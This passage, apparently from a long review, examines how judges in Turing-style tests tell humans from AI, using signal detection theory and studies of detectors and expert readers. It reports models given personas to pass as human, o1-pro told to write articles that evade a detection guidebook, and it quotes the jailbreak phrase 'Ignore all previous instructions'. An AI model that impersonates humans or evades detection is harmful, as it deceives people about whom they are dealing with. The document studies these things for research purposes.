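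Judges often mistake people for machines. They recognised only 66% of the human respondents as human in the 2023 test, and 71% in the live games that Rathi and colleagues studied. The same thing happened at the first Loebner contest, where Shieber was a referee. Equipment trouble had left only two people among the eight respondents. One of them, Lisette Gozo, talked about women's clothing and was ranked the most human overall, though one judge placed two programs above her. The other, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges took her for a computer. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Clay lost marks for doing something well, as did the woman in Hayes and Ford's account whose paragraphs were too well composed.

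### Students against online workers

Respondents may also be more convincing when they share a background with the judge. LLaMa with its persona won 65% of its games among online workers but only 45% among students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could check whether a respondent knew the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. To compensate, the researchers had given the models some of this background, including the current psychology courses.

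Shared knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason, because all six machines did worse against students. ELIZA's win rate was nine percentage points lower, even though judges don't need to know the campus to expose it. The students also did better with almost every kind of question, so their advantage didn't depend on asking about university life. GPT-4.5 with its persona lost only six points and still beat the students' classmates more than two thirds of the time.

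Age may also have contributed to the difference. The students were about 21 on average and the online workers 39, while the machine's persona was 19 in both groups. The machine was therefore imitating someone much like the students it competed against, whereas the online workers were often twice the persona's age and may have written more carefully, and so looked more like machines.

In each group, the judges and the human respondents came from the same pool. The students may have been better at recognising people or better at being recognised as human, and the win rates don't show which. An experimenter could find out by having students judge online workers and online workers judge students.

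## Is the machine convincing, or is the judge missing the evidence?

The same uncertainty about judges and respondents affects any result near chance, such as the Finnish one. ChatGPT's answers may not have differed from the Finns' in any way a judge could use, or the judges may have missed the difference or misread it, as many seem to have done when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person.

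In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) call it a failure of encoding when the texts carry no information about who wrote them, and a failure of readout when the texts carry that information but the judge doesn't extract it. No judge could do better than guessing after a failure of encoding, but a better judge might succeed after a failure of readout, and in that case we learn more about the judge than about the machine. Telling the two apart requires examining the texts as well as the verdicts, or giving the texts to a different judge.

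### Sensitivity and bias

A judge can also score badly without missing any evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben each talk to 100 people and 100 machines, one at a time, and label each one "human" or "machine". Anna labels 69 of the people and 31 of the machines "human". Ben labels 93 of the people and 69 of the machines "human". Anna looks like the better judge, because she is right 69% of the time and Ben only 62%, and machines fool Ben more than twice as often.

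Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence, assumes that each respondent makes a more or less human impression on the judge. People seem more human than machines on average, but the impressions overlap, so a stiff person can seem less human than a lively machine. The judge sets a threshold and says "human" whenever an impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the average impressions that people and machines make, in standard deviations. Bias depends on where the judge sets the threshold.

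If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, the formula is:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of people the judge calls human, F is the share of machines the judge calls human, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The z-values for 31%, 69% and 93% are about −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

- Anna: 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1
- Ben: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good at telling people from machines, but Ben says "human" more readily. In *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of teaching notes for psychologists, Georgeson warns that the percentage of correct answers always underestimates a biased judge's sensitivity.

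In a three-party test, a judge can't call both respondents human but may still favour whichever comes first.

Sensitivity can also be negative. A judge with a d' well below zero can tell people from machines but labels them the wrong way round, unlike a judge with a d' of zero, who can't tell them apart. Jones and Bergen's judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73% of games, well above chance, so they must have noticed a real difference and misread it. GPT-4.5 was very convincing, but the judges' responses show that it was, strictly speaking, distinguishable from a person.

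### Two answers to a short story

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler task than conversation to separate encoding from readout. Each judge read a short story involving, for example, a lie or an ironic remark, followed by two answers to a question about a character's thoughts or behaviour. A person wrote one answer and a GPT model wrote the other. The stories came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how well people understand mental states. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the writer by faulty reasoning about the character. This left 119 pairs with an answer from GPT-4 and 120 with one from GPT-5.

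Half the judges had to find the human answer, and the other half the AI answer. They then rated their confidence and explained their choice. Each of the 3,824 human judges made one decision. GPT-4 also judged the pairs that contained its own answers, and GPT-5 did the same with its own.

| Judge | AI answers by | Instruction | Sensitivity (d') | Correct, if unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 1.36 | 75% |
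| People | GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 0.79 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the human | −1.11 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 2.09 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the human | 2.01 | 84% |

The last column converts each sensitivity (d') into the percentage of correct choices for a judge who favours neither the first nor the second answer. This percentage is the share of a bell curve that lies below half of d'. Percentages are easier to compare with other experiments than d' values are, because researchers calculate d' for a choice between two texts in different ways. Georgeson's formula, unlike Zhao and colleagues', divides by the square root of two.

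The percentages are approximate, and those for GPT-5 as judge are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated sensitivity separately for each pair, from only eight verdicts per instruction, and adjusted perfect scores because the formula doesn't work for them. With so few verdicts, a judge who made no mistakes would score only about 2.6.

To measure how much evidence of authorship the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and emotional language. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93% accuracy. The human judges did far worse, which suggests that much of their difficulty came from missing evidence that was in the text.

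But GPT-5 was also more convincing than GPT-4. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, which means its error rate more than tripled, from less than 2% to more than 7%. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's were about as long as people's, and the main signs that a machine had written them were denser punctuation and a lack of typos.

Human judges successfully identified GPT-4 by relying heavily on the length of its answers. With GPT-5, length no longer helped, but they still gave it weight and made little use of punctuation and typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying a rule of thumb that suited earlier chatbots. Frequent chatbot users did this less when looking for the AI answer. Judges can learn to recognise a machine, as Hayes and Ford said of ELIZA, but what they learn goes out of date.

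The classifier had an advantage over the human judges because it learnt from many pairs labelled by author, whereas each judge saw one pair and got no feedback. Its 93% score shows that the pairs contained evidence of who wrote what, but not that an ordinary reader could have been expected to find it. GPT-5's success as a judge is stronger evidence that a reader could, because GPT-5 also had no labelled examples to learn from in the experiment.

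If the classifier had failed, that wouldn't have proved that the information wasn't encoded, because other features might have worked. Hayes and Ford's objection to testing for the absence of a difference therefore applies to automatic judges too.

### Find the human, or find the machine

Each pair had one human answer and one AI answer, so a judge who finds one has also found the other. Whether judges are told to look for the AI or the human should therefore make no difference, and it made hardly any when GPT-5 was the judge. But people judging GPT-5's answers would be right about 65% of the time when looking for the AI and 55% when looking for the human.

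Whether judges were told to find the AI or the human seems to have changed what they paid attention to. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the features that predicted judges' choices matched those that distinguished AI answers from human ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match was 0.62 for judges looking for the AI and 0.35 for those looking for the human. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of how AI writes than of how a typical person writes, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

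GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer both when asked to find the AI's answer and when asked to find the human's. The longer answer was usually the AI's, so this choice was usually right for the first question and wrong for the second, which explains GPT-4's negative score. Length was the most informative feature in the texts, but GPT-4 didn't consistently link it to one kind of author.

If the instruction has the same effect on people in conversation, the wording of a Turing-style test could change its result. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to find the human, and the same judges might have been harder to fool if asked to find the AI.

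### The reasons judges give

Experimenters often ask judges to explain their verdicts and then count the reasons. This works only if people know what influenced them, so Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their choices. They used GPT-4o to record which features each explanation mentioned and whether the judge took them as signs of a person or an AI. Two researchers checked the coding for a tenth of the explanations and largely agreed with it.

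Among people who judged GPT-4's answers, the match between stated reasons and actual choices was about 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Counting the reasons people give is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to how a group decides. It worked less well for GPT-5's answers, where the features people mentioned when looking for the AI matched the ones they had used no better than chance.

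GPT-5 judged much better than people but explained its choices less accurately, with a match of only 0.30 between its explanations and its choices. It often mentioned features that affected its choices but sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. For example, it described greater detail and a more analytical tone as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated both as signs of a person.

Some of this mismatch may come from the method, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant. If analytical answers also tend to have dense punctuation, a judge could sincerely report that analytical answers seem artificial, while the analysis attributes the effect to punctuation. Since each judge made only one decision, the comparison also can't show whether a particular judge's explanation was accurate.

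The same caution applies to Jones and Bergen's finding that judges most often cited linguistic style. Judges may have reported only what they thought they noticed, and finding out what actually swayed them would require comparing their verdicts with the texts.

### How far this is from Turing's game

The judges in Zhao and colleagues' study read two isolated answers and couldn't ask questions. The models were also not told to imitate a person, which is partly why GPT-5 was easy to identify. In their persona prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model never to end a sentence with a full stop and to leave out apostrophes. Instructions like these could remove much of the evidence that the classifier found in GPT-5's punctuation and spelling.

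The results therefore show that people overlook differences between human and machine writing, but not how many such differences would remain in a conversation with a machine pretending to be human.

### Does it help to ask the questions?

Rathi and colleagues tested how much judges gain from holding the conversation themselves. They had 111 students play 616 two-party games of up to five minutes each. Another 50 students from the same population then each read and judged 50 of the transcripts. GPT-4o also judged the transcripts.

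| Judge | People recognised | Machines recognised | Overall accuracy | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who held the conversation | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.8 |
| Students who read the transcript | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.7 |

The difference between 64% and 60% could be due to chance. An earlier version of the experiment found a gap of about 16 percentage points, but its readers and live judges came from different populations.

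Questioning helped surprisingly little, given that the live judges could follow up on a suspicious reply and see how long each reply took, and that taking part may have kept them more alert. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the judges didn't know which questions would expose a machine, or that current models answer all kinds of questions well. The judges and the readers were also students from the same population and may have had similar ideas about AI, so the readers would probably have asked much the same questions.

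The experiment doesn't show that questions are useless, however, because the readers could see the live judges' questions and the answers to them. They could benefit from any question that exposed the machine, but they couldn't choose what to ask. The result is mildly reassuring for the sociologists' four-step method, in which new judges read finished dialogues, but those judges belong to the group in question and may have better questions of their own to ask.

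The overall accuracies in the table are also misleading because a machine was the respondent in 395 of the 616 games. A judge who always answered "AI" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the live judges. This imbalance lowered GPT-4o's accuracy the most, because GPT-4o judged 81% of all respondents to be human.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. The d' values calculated from the percentages in the table suggest that it was about as sensitive as the students who read the same transcripts. Its main problem, like Ben's, was a strong bias towards answering "human". The calculation is rough, since it combines machines that were easy and hard to recognise and assumes bell curves of equal width, but it suggests that GPT-4o was a much less inept judge than the 49% figure implies.

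Bias doesn't explain every mistake. The students who read transcripts judged one GPT-4o persona human significantly more often than they did real people. The students must have noticed a difference between the persona and real people, and mistaken it for a sign of humanity.

### The inverted Turing test

The idea of using a machine as the judge dates from the 1990s. In *Seeing things as people*, Watt (1998) argues that Turing's test depends on the judge's common-sense psychology, the natural ability to think about other minds. This ability can lead people to see a mind where there isn't one, or to miss one that is there. His article *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* proposes making a machine the judge, to see whether it attributes minds as people do.

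To pass Watt's test, a machine has to be about as good as a person at telling people from machines. It should expose the machines that a human judge could expose and be fooled by those that would fool a human judge, so a machine that is much better than people at spotting machines fails.

Watt considers the objection that the inverted test is redundant because a judge in an ordinary Turing test could ask the respondent to assess somebody else's mind. He largely accepts this in principle, but he thinks people attribute minds so readily that, in practice, they may not critically examine a machine's ability to do the same unless it has to act as judge.

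A machine judge might also have an advantage if it can recognise its own kind. Watt compares this to a judge who can ask about eye colour when one of the respondents is the judge's identical twin. Watt would choose the participants to prevent this. GPT-5 may have had such an advantage when it judged GPT-5's answers, though GPT-4 also judged its own answers and did badly.

GPT-4o failed Watt's test because its verdicts didn't match people's closely enough. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.20 with the live judges, while students who read transcripts scored 0.43. GPT-5 failed because it outperformed people by so much. But students who read the same transcripts agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.54, and Rathi and colleagues question whether matching any particular person's verdicts would mean much.

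### Why GPT-4o and GPT-5 got such different results

GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o, and the two had different tasks. GPT-4o saw one transcript at a time, so it could call nearly everyone human, whereas GPT-5 had to choose between two answers. GPT-4o also judged machines posing as people, including a persona that it mistook for a person 95% of the time, while GPT-5 judged answers from a model that had not been told to seem human.

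*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because many judges assess the same texts. The task is to identify the human respondent in each of 557 pairs of longer conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. The people who held these conversations were right 55% of the time. GPT-4 scored 48%, GPT-5.1 up to 68%, GPT-5.5 up to 76%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to 78%.

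Newer models tend to be better judges, even when judging the same texts. But GPT-5.5 and Claude came out after the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues point out that both may have been trained on those models' writing. It isn't known whether they would do as well with models of their own generation.

Disguise mattered a great deal too:

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
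|---|---|---|
| People who held the conversation | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

With the persona prompt, even the best language models did little better than chance. GPT-5's success with the short stories is therefore less impressive, since it might have done much worse if the answers had come from a model playing a character.

The conversations still contained usable evidence. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI writing, scored 89% and did about as well when the machine had a persona. Hager and colleagues say it uses the probability of each word, since language models tend to choose more likely words than people do. ELIZA is obviously not human, and GPT-5.5 and Claude always identified it. But it doesn't write like a language model, and GPTZero identified it only 59% of the time.

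Hager and colleagues also trained a small language model on labelled pairs, and it reached 78%. A classifier that used only the frequency of the respondents' words did no better than chance, so a list of suspicious words would not have been enough.

Watt wanted the inverted test to show whether a machine understands minds. However, GPTZero outperformed people and language models by using statistics about words, which required no understanding of what the respondents were thinking. As Hager and colleagues recognise, accuracy in this task is therefore doubtful evidence that a judge understands minds.

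### Indistinguishable to whom, and on what evidence?

Whether a machine with a persona is indistinguishable from a person depends on the judge, so a claim that the two are indistinguishable should name the judge. In the same set of conversations, human judges mistook the machine for the person more often than not, GPT-5.5 and Claude did slightly better than chance, and GPTZero was usually right.

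A test report should also say what evidence the judge had. A judge might see one answer, a whole transcript or many labelled examples, and might or might not choose the questions. More evidence ought to help. Suppose someone can identify the human author of a single answer with a d' of 0.27, or 55% accuracy. If 16 answers from each source gave independent evidence and the judge combined them perfectly, d' would be four times as high and accuracy would be about 71%.

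More text doesn't always help the judge. Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between conversation length and how accurately judges identified the human, and in Rathi and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o was less accurate on longer transcripts. A longer conversation may give the machine more chances to make a mistake, but it also gives a well-chosen persona more time to convince the judge.

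The right judge and evidence depend on what the test is for. A test of whether a machine writes exactly as people do should use the best detector available, because one reliable detector is enough to show that it doesn't. To measure credible membership, the judges should be members of the group, with the evidence they would normally have. If Finns accept ChatGPT's answers and only a program like GPTZero flags those answers as machine-written, ChatGPT still has credible membership among those Finns.

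The Finnish result is therefore more limited than the word "indistinguishable" suggests, since it holds only for those judges and the few answers each of them saw. Training a classifier on those answers and testing it on others could show whether the judges missed something.

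## Do better questions and knowledge of AI make better judges?

Other judges might have caught ChatGPT in Finland by asking better questions or by knowing more about what it can write. People can learn both, so it's worth knowing whether either helps. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who sorted judges' questions or reasons into categories and checked how often each category went with a correct verdict.

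### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of conversations in their three-party games, such as questions about the respondent's job or what they had done that day. Judges asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% of games. They asked outright whether the respondent was human in 19%, and about the weather, the game's interface or other immediate surroundings in 13%. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, the category that includes Turing's sum and chess problem. The figures total more than 100% because one game could include several kinds of question.

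Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as the classic "Ignore all previous instructions." Few judges tried either. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so these subjects may be fairly easy to imitate.

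Questions about human experience had looked useful in the 2024 two-party test, where Jones and Bergen found 75% accuracy in games that included them, compared with about 60% overall. Accuracy was 78% in games with questions about logic and maths, and 80% in games where the judge accused the respondent of being an AI. Newer models may be better at describing experiences, but the test format had also changed.

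The 80% is only five percentage points better than chance, because so many of the respondents were machines that random accusations would have been right 75% of the time.

### Five strategies in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 rounds of their Finnish games by what the judge based the verdict on, which was not always what the question was about. If a judge asked about personal taste but decided from the spelling, the round counted as linguistic.

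| Strategy | What the judge relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfhood | Memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 (41%) | 0.14 |
| Linguistic | Slang, grammar, spelling, turns of phrase | 58 (33%) | −0.35 |
| Technical | Known or supposed abilities and habits of language models | 24 (13%) | 0.29 |
| Situated | Signs of a body and senses in a particular place | 14 (8%) | 0.00 |
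| Sequential | Consistency with earlier answers | 9 (5%) | −0.11 |

Half the judges began with a linguistic verdict. This strategy did worst, producing 20 more wrong verdicts than right ones. In the other 120 rounds combined, right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by 16, a ratio of 0.13.

The positive results are weaker than the negative one. Segersven and Henttonen compared the rounds that used each strategy with all the other rounds. For linguistic verdicts, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments (p < .001). For selfhood verdicts, p was .043, just under the conventional limit of .05. For technical verdicts it was .059, just over the limit, although the paper's table describes them as significantly more often correct than incorrect. The comparison also makes the selfhood and technical strategies look better, because the other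 rounds included the linguistic ones, which went badly. The technical result comes from 24 rounds, with seven more right verdicts than wrong. If three of the right verdicts had been wrong, the difference would have been one.

The categories are also hard to apply. For example, a judge who writes that an answer sounds like ChatGPT could be making a linguistic point or a technical one. The two researchers coded the rounds independently, assigned different strategies to 69 of them (39%), and settled these by discussion. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is usually called moderate. In categories with 9, 14 or 24 rounds, moving a few rounds to another category could change the ratio noticeably.

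Judges' confidence did not indicate which strategy worked. Judges who had relied on selfhood at least once were less confident in their final verdict than those who never had, even though verdicts based on selfhood were right more often than wrong.

### A good question or a good judge?

None of these figures shows that asking a particular question causes better verdicts. Suppose one judge in five is right 80% of the time, whatever they ask, and the rest guess. The good judges make a strange remark in half their games, and the guessers in a tenth of theirs. Judges will then be right in 67% of games with a strange remark and 54% of games without one, even though the remarks have no effect. Jones and Bergen say they cannot tell whether strange remarks and jailbreaks worked or whether skilful judges happened to use them.

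Judges may also choose a question because they are already suspicious. A judge who has noticed something odd may accuse the respondent of being an AI, or test it with a logic puzzle, and then give a correct verdict they would have reached without asking. Jones and Bergen found that accusations tended to come before correct identifications, but they call their 2024 data purely correlational.

The Finnish study has a slightly different problem because the researchers coded explanations that judges wrote after seeing both answers. If ChatGPT produced the kind of tidy, balanced paragraph people associate with chatbots, the judge would probably mention it and be right, which would count as a success for the technical strategy. If neither answer contained such a sign, the judge had to rely on something else. The technical strategy may therefore have done well because judges used it mostly when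 the evidence was good.

The same reasoning cannot explain the linguistic result. If judges had turned to grammar and slang only when the answers offered nothing better, they would have been guessing, and their ratio would have been near zero. The actual ratio was −0.35, which means that judges who relied on these clues did worse than guessing.

In California, students asked more logic and maths questions than online workers, who more often asked about emotions or tried to get the respondent to say something taboo. This difference does not explain the students' better results, because they also tended to do better than online workers who asked the same kind of question. That comparison roughly separates the effect of the questions from the effect of who asked them.

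To measure a question's effect, an experimenter would have to tell some randomly chosen judges to ask it. Jones and Bergen suggest this, but their judges always chose their own questions.

### Colloquial Finnish as a false clue

The most common linguistic clue in the Finnish games was *puhekieli*, or colloquial spoken language. Segersven and Henttonen give an example of how it misled judges. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The first answer said, in casual Finnish, not to stress so much about what others think. The second recommended starting to exercise earlier and investing in Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge picked the first as human because it lacked a comma and contained "mee", a spoken form translated as "gonna". The judge ignored the content, although the second answer was more specific.

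Sixteen judges mentioned colloquial language as a clue, in 23 rounds altogether, and every time they took it as a sign of a person. They were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The ratio over all 178 rounds was −0.02. Without the 23 rounds, 64 correct, 55 incorrect and 36 undecided verdicts remain:

(64 − 55) / 155 ≈ 0.06

This one mistake was enough to turn a slightly positive ratio into a slightly negative one, but avoiding it would not have made the judges successful. A ratio of 0.06 over the remaining 155 rounds is still well within the range that guessing would produce, and leaving out rounds because they went badly makes the judges look better than they were. Even if they had read the clue correctly, turning the 15 wrong verdicts into right ones and the 2 right ones into wrong ones, the ratio over all 178 rounds would have been only about 0.12. These ratios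 also describe single rounds, whereas ChatGPT passed the test based on the judges' final verdicts.

Other linguistic clues also misled judges. Segersven and Henttonen probably coded all 23 rounds as linguistic. If so, the remaining 35 linguistic rounds had a ratio of −0.20.

In the sociologists' games between people, by contrast, language has consistently been the most accurate clue, because outsiders get the local style slightly wrong. The Finnish judges used this method, which works on human impostors, but ChatGPT's persona prompt included instructions to use everyday expressions and avoid writing too formally, and it could follow them.

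### Trusting an informal tone

Judges in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test also used informality as a clue, and it could count for or against a respondent depending on whether it seemed natural. An informal tone and spelling mistakes were among the main reasons judges gave for deciding that a respondent was human. But judges who decided they had met an AI often said that it was too informal or seemed to be forcing a persona.

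Rathi and colleagues found much the same cues among students who held conversations and students who only read them. Perfect grammar, excessive formality and trying too hard suggested an AI, while an informal tone and a good backstory suggested a person. When GPT-4o acted as judge, it cited politeness and perfect grammar as signs of AI much more often than people did, and humour or an informal tone as signs of a person. A persona prompt of a few lines can make an AI show all of these signs of a person.

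In the three-party games, the reasons that went with the most accurate verdicts were harder to supply. Jones and Bergen found that judges were often right when they objected to how a respondent handled questions, for example that it always returned them, and when they chose as human a respondent who lacked knowledge that, as one judge put it, "any AI should know". That judge relied on a correct belief, that models know more than most people, instead of looking for something a machine could not do.

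### What AI literacy means

Segersven and Henttonen blame the colloquial-language error on poor AI literacy. The term has a broader meaning in education. Long and Magerko's influential 2020 definition, which Segersven and Mannila quote, describes the competences people need to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko's framework covers what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how they perceive it.

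A judge in a Turing-style test mainly needs to know what AI can do. Someone who can explain how a chatbot predicts the next word may still not realise that it can write spoken Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen mostly use knowledge of AI in this narrower sense, to mean a realistic idea of what AI can and cannot do compared with people who know a field.

Their explanation is plausible, but they had no separate measure of AI literacy. They infer low literacy from the same errors it is supposed to explain. In a registration questionnaire, 18% of people said they used language models daily, but the researchers did not link the questionnaire answers to the games, so they cannot tell whether daily users made the error less often. They could have measured AI literacy independently by asking people before the game, for example, whether ChatGPT can write convincing colloquial Finnish.

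A judge who treats colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human assumes both that a machine is unlikely to write it and that the other participants are likely to. The second assumption may have been just as mistaken as the first. The participants were older on average than the character ChatGPT was playing, and many seem to have written fairly standard Finnish. Knowing more about AI would not have corrected a judge's wrong idea of how the other participants write.

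### Do people who know more about AI judge better?

Several experiments have found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and their self-reported knowledge and use of AI. In 2024, Jones and Bergen predicted that people who knew more about language models would be better at spotting them, but found no effect of either knowledge or frequent chatbot use. In their three-party games, they found no consistent effect of knowledge or use when games lasted five minutes, and no effect when they lasted fifteen. The students who read transcripts for Rathi and colleagues were no more accurate if they reported more knowledge of language models, more experience with them or a higher opinion of the models' intelligence.

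These results count against a large effect of AI literacy, but the studies could have missed a modest one. Each judge in the five-minute games gave only about four verdicts. A judge who is right half the time will get all four right or all four wrong by luck in one case out of eight. This noise makes a weak relation between knowledge and accuracy hard to detect. Rathi and colleagues had 50 verdicts from each reader but only 50 readers. People are also poor at rating their own knowledge. The students in Jones and Bergen's games could estimate their own accuracy to some extent, but the online workers could not.

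Zhao and colleagues found that judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better than less frequent users at picking out GPT-5's answers, but no better at picking out GPT-4's answers to the short stories. With GPT-5, the frequent users gave more weight to the punctuation and lack of typos that distinguished its answers from people's. They had no advantage when asked to find the human answer.

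That is odd, since identifying either answer in a pair also identifies the other. Perhaps frequent users know what a chatbot sounds like but do not use this knowledge when they are looking for a person. Frequent users may also differ from other people in age or education, so the experiment does not show that using chatbots caused the difference.

### Readers who almost never miss

The strongest evidence that some people are much better than others at telling AI writing from human writing comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under a thousand words and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length.

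The study began with five readers and 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the readers did not use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, and their results were close to chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and all four did about as well.

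| Readers | AI articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly flagged | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with little or no use of AI for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Five who often used AI for writing | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

The inexperienced readers did not know how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence at 4.0 on average on a five-point scale, against 4.4 for the experienced readers. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought correct grammar suggested a person, although the articles by people had more mistakes. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

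The five experienced readers went on to judge four more sets of 60 articles, including some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that they had not encountered before. Across all five sets, their majority vote was right on 299 of 300 articles. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were correct.

Five people are too few to show how common this ability is. They were also freelancers who edited or wrote for a living, so their skill with prose may matter as much as their experience with AI. The four later recruits are better evidence because the researchers chose them by background and they performed as predicted, but that background included both skill with prose and experience with AI.

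Russell and colleagues did not test their readers on chats, so it is also uncertain how far the skill would carry over to conversation. An article of several hundred words contains far more evidence than a chat in which each message is a line or two long. A reply such as "idk, probably just stay home" has little room for overused words or neat conclusions.

### Exposure, knowledge and skill

The contrast between these readers and ordinary chatbot users makes more sense if exposure to AI, knowledge about it and skill in recognising it are separate. Most judges in recent Turing-style tests have probably read a good deal of AI-written text, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to notice its prose. An editor who has to make AI text sound natural looks for the features that give it away, and already knows that AI wrote it. This may be why people who used AI for writing did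 so well, while general use often made no difference. Nobody has yet tested that explanation by assigning people to one kind of use or the other.

Knowledge consists of facts a person could state, for example that GPT-4o overuses "crucial", or that a model can write colloquial Finnish. Facts like the second can prevent a specific mistake but may do less to improve a judge overall. Russell and colleagues paid their experienced readers to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o as a judge. Without the guidebook, GPT-4o caught 71% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. With it, the figures were 76% and 9%. Sensitivity (d') was about 2.1 in both cases, so the guidebook mainly made GPT-4o slightly more likely to label any article as AI. People might use such a list better than GPT-4o did, but the result suggests that a list of clues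 does not necessarily pass on the skill of those who wrote it.

Skill usually needs practice, and practice works best when people find out whether they were right. The readers in Rathi and colleagues' experiment each judged 50 transcripts but learned the answers only at the end, and they did not improve as they went. Jones and Bergen propose letting judges practise with feedback, which the Finnish tool could also provide.

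### Clues that expire

Even skilled judges have to update their knowledge as AI models change. When Zhao and colleagues showed judges GPT-5's answers, those who still relied on length were in this respect worse prepared than someone with no opinion about length.

Clues also vary between models of the same period. One experienced reader in Russell and colleagues' study relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. When the AI articles came from Claude, the share this reader caught fell from 97% to 80%, and the share of human-written articles the reader wrongly flagged rose from zero to 30%.

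A prompt can remove a clue without any change to the model. For the last 60 articles, Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that a reader following the guidebook would not detect. Publishing a list of clues therefore helps people who want to disguise AI text as well as those who want to recognise it. Whoever writes the persona prompt can also prepare the model for jailbreaks by telling it to treat them as a joke.

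One of the five experienced readers made the same mistake as the Finnish judges. This reader caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets. But o1-pro used more contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of a person, and the reader caught only 17% of its articles. The reader caught none of the disguised articles.

The other four still caught 87% to 100% of the disguised articles, though one of them also wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones. The disguise hid only some of the clues. Readers cited vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for o1-pro's ordinary articles and in 42% for its disguised ones. But they noticed that the disguised articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human-written articles did.

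## What can a comparison between tests show, and what can it not?

A single score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with, because judges differ and their clues go out of date. But researchers report results in different measures, which have to be converted before they can be compared. Jones and Bergen count how often the machine wins, Temtsin and colleagues count correct identifications, and the sociologists use the identification ratio or the pass rate.

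### One scale for the scores

The two sociological measures are:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

pass rate = 1 − identification ratio, written as a percentage

If every judge has to choose, a win rate can be converted into the ratio and the pass rate. When judges pick the machine as the human in a share *w* of games, they are wrong in *w* of the games and right in 1 − *w*, so the ratio is 1 − 2*w* and the pass rate is 2*w*. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% becomes a ratio of −0.46 and a pass rate of 146%.

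| Imitator | Correct / incorrect / undecided | Identification ratio | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, United States | 69 / 185 / – | −0.46 | 146% |
| GPT-5 with persona, United States, 15 minutes | 61 / 89 / – | −0.19 | 119% |
| Men posing as women, New Zealand | 16 / 21 / – | −0.14 | 114% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 17 / 16 / 3 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Blind people posing as sighted | not given | 0.14 | 86% |
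| ELIZA, United States, 5 minutes | 102 / 31 / – | 0.53 | 47% |
| Sighted people posing as blind | not given | 0.87 | 13% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, New Zealand | 36 / 1 / – | 0.95 | 5% |

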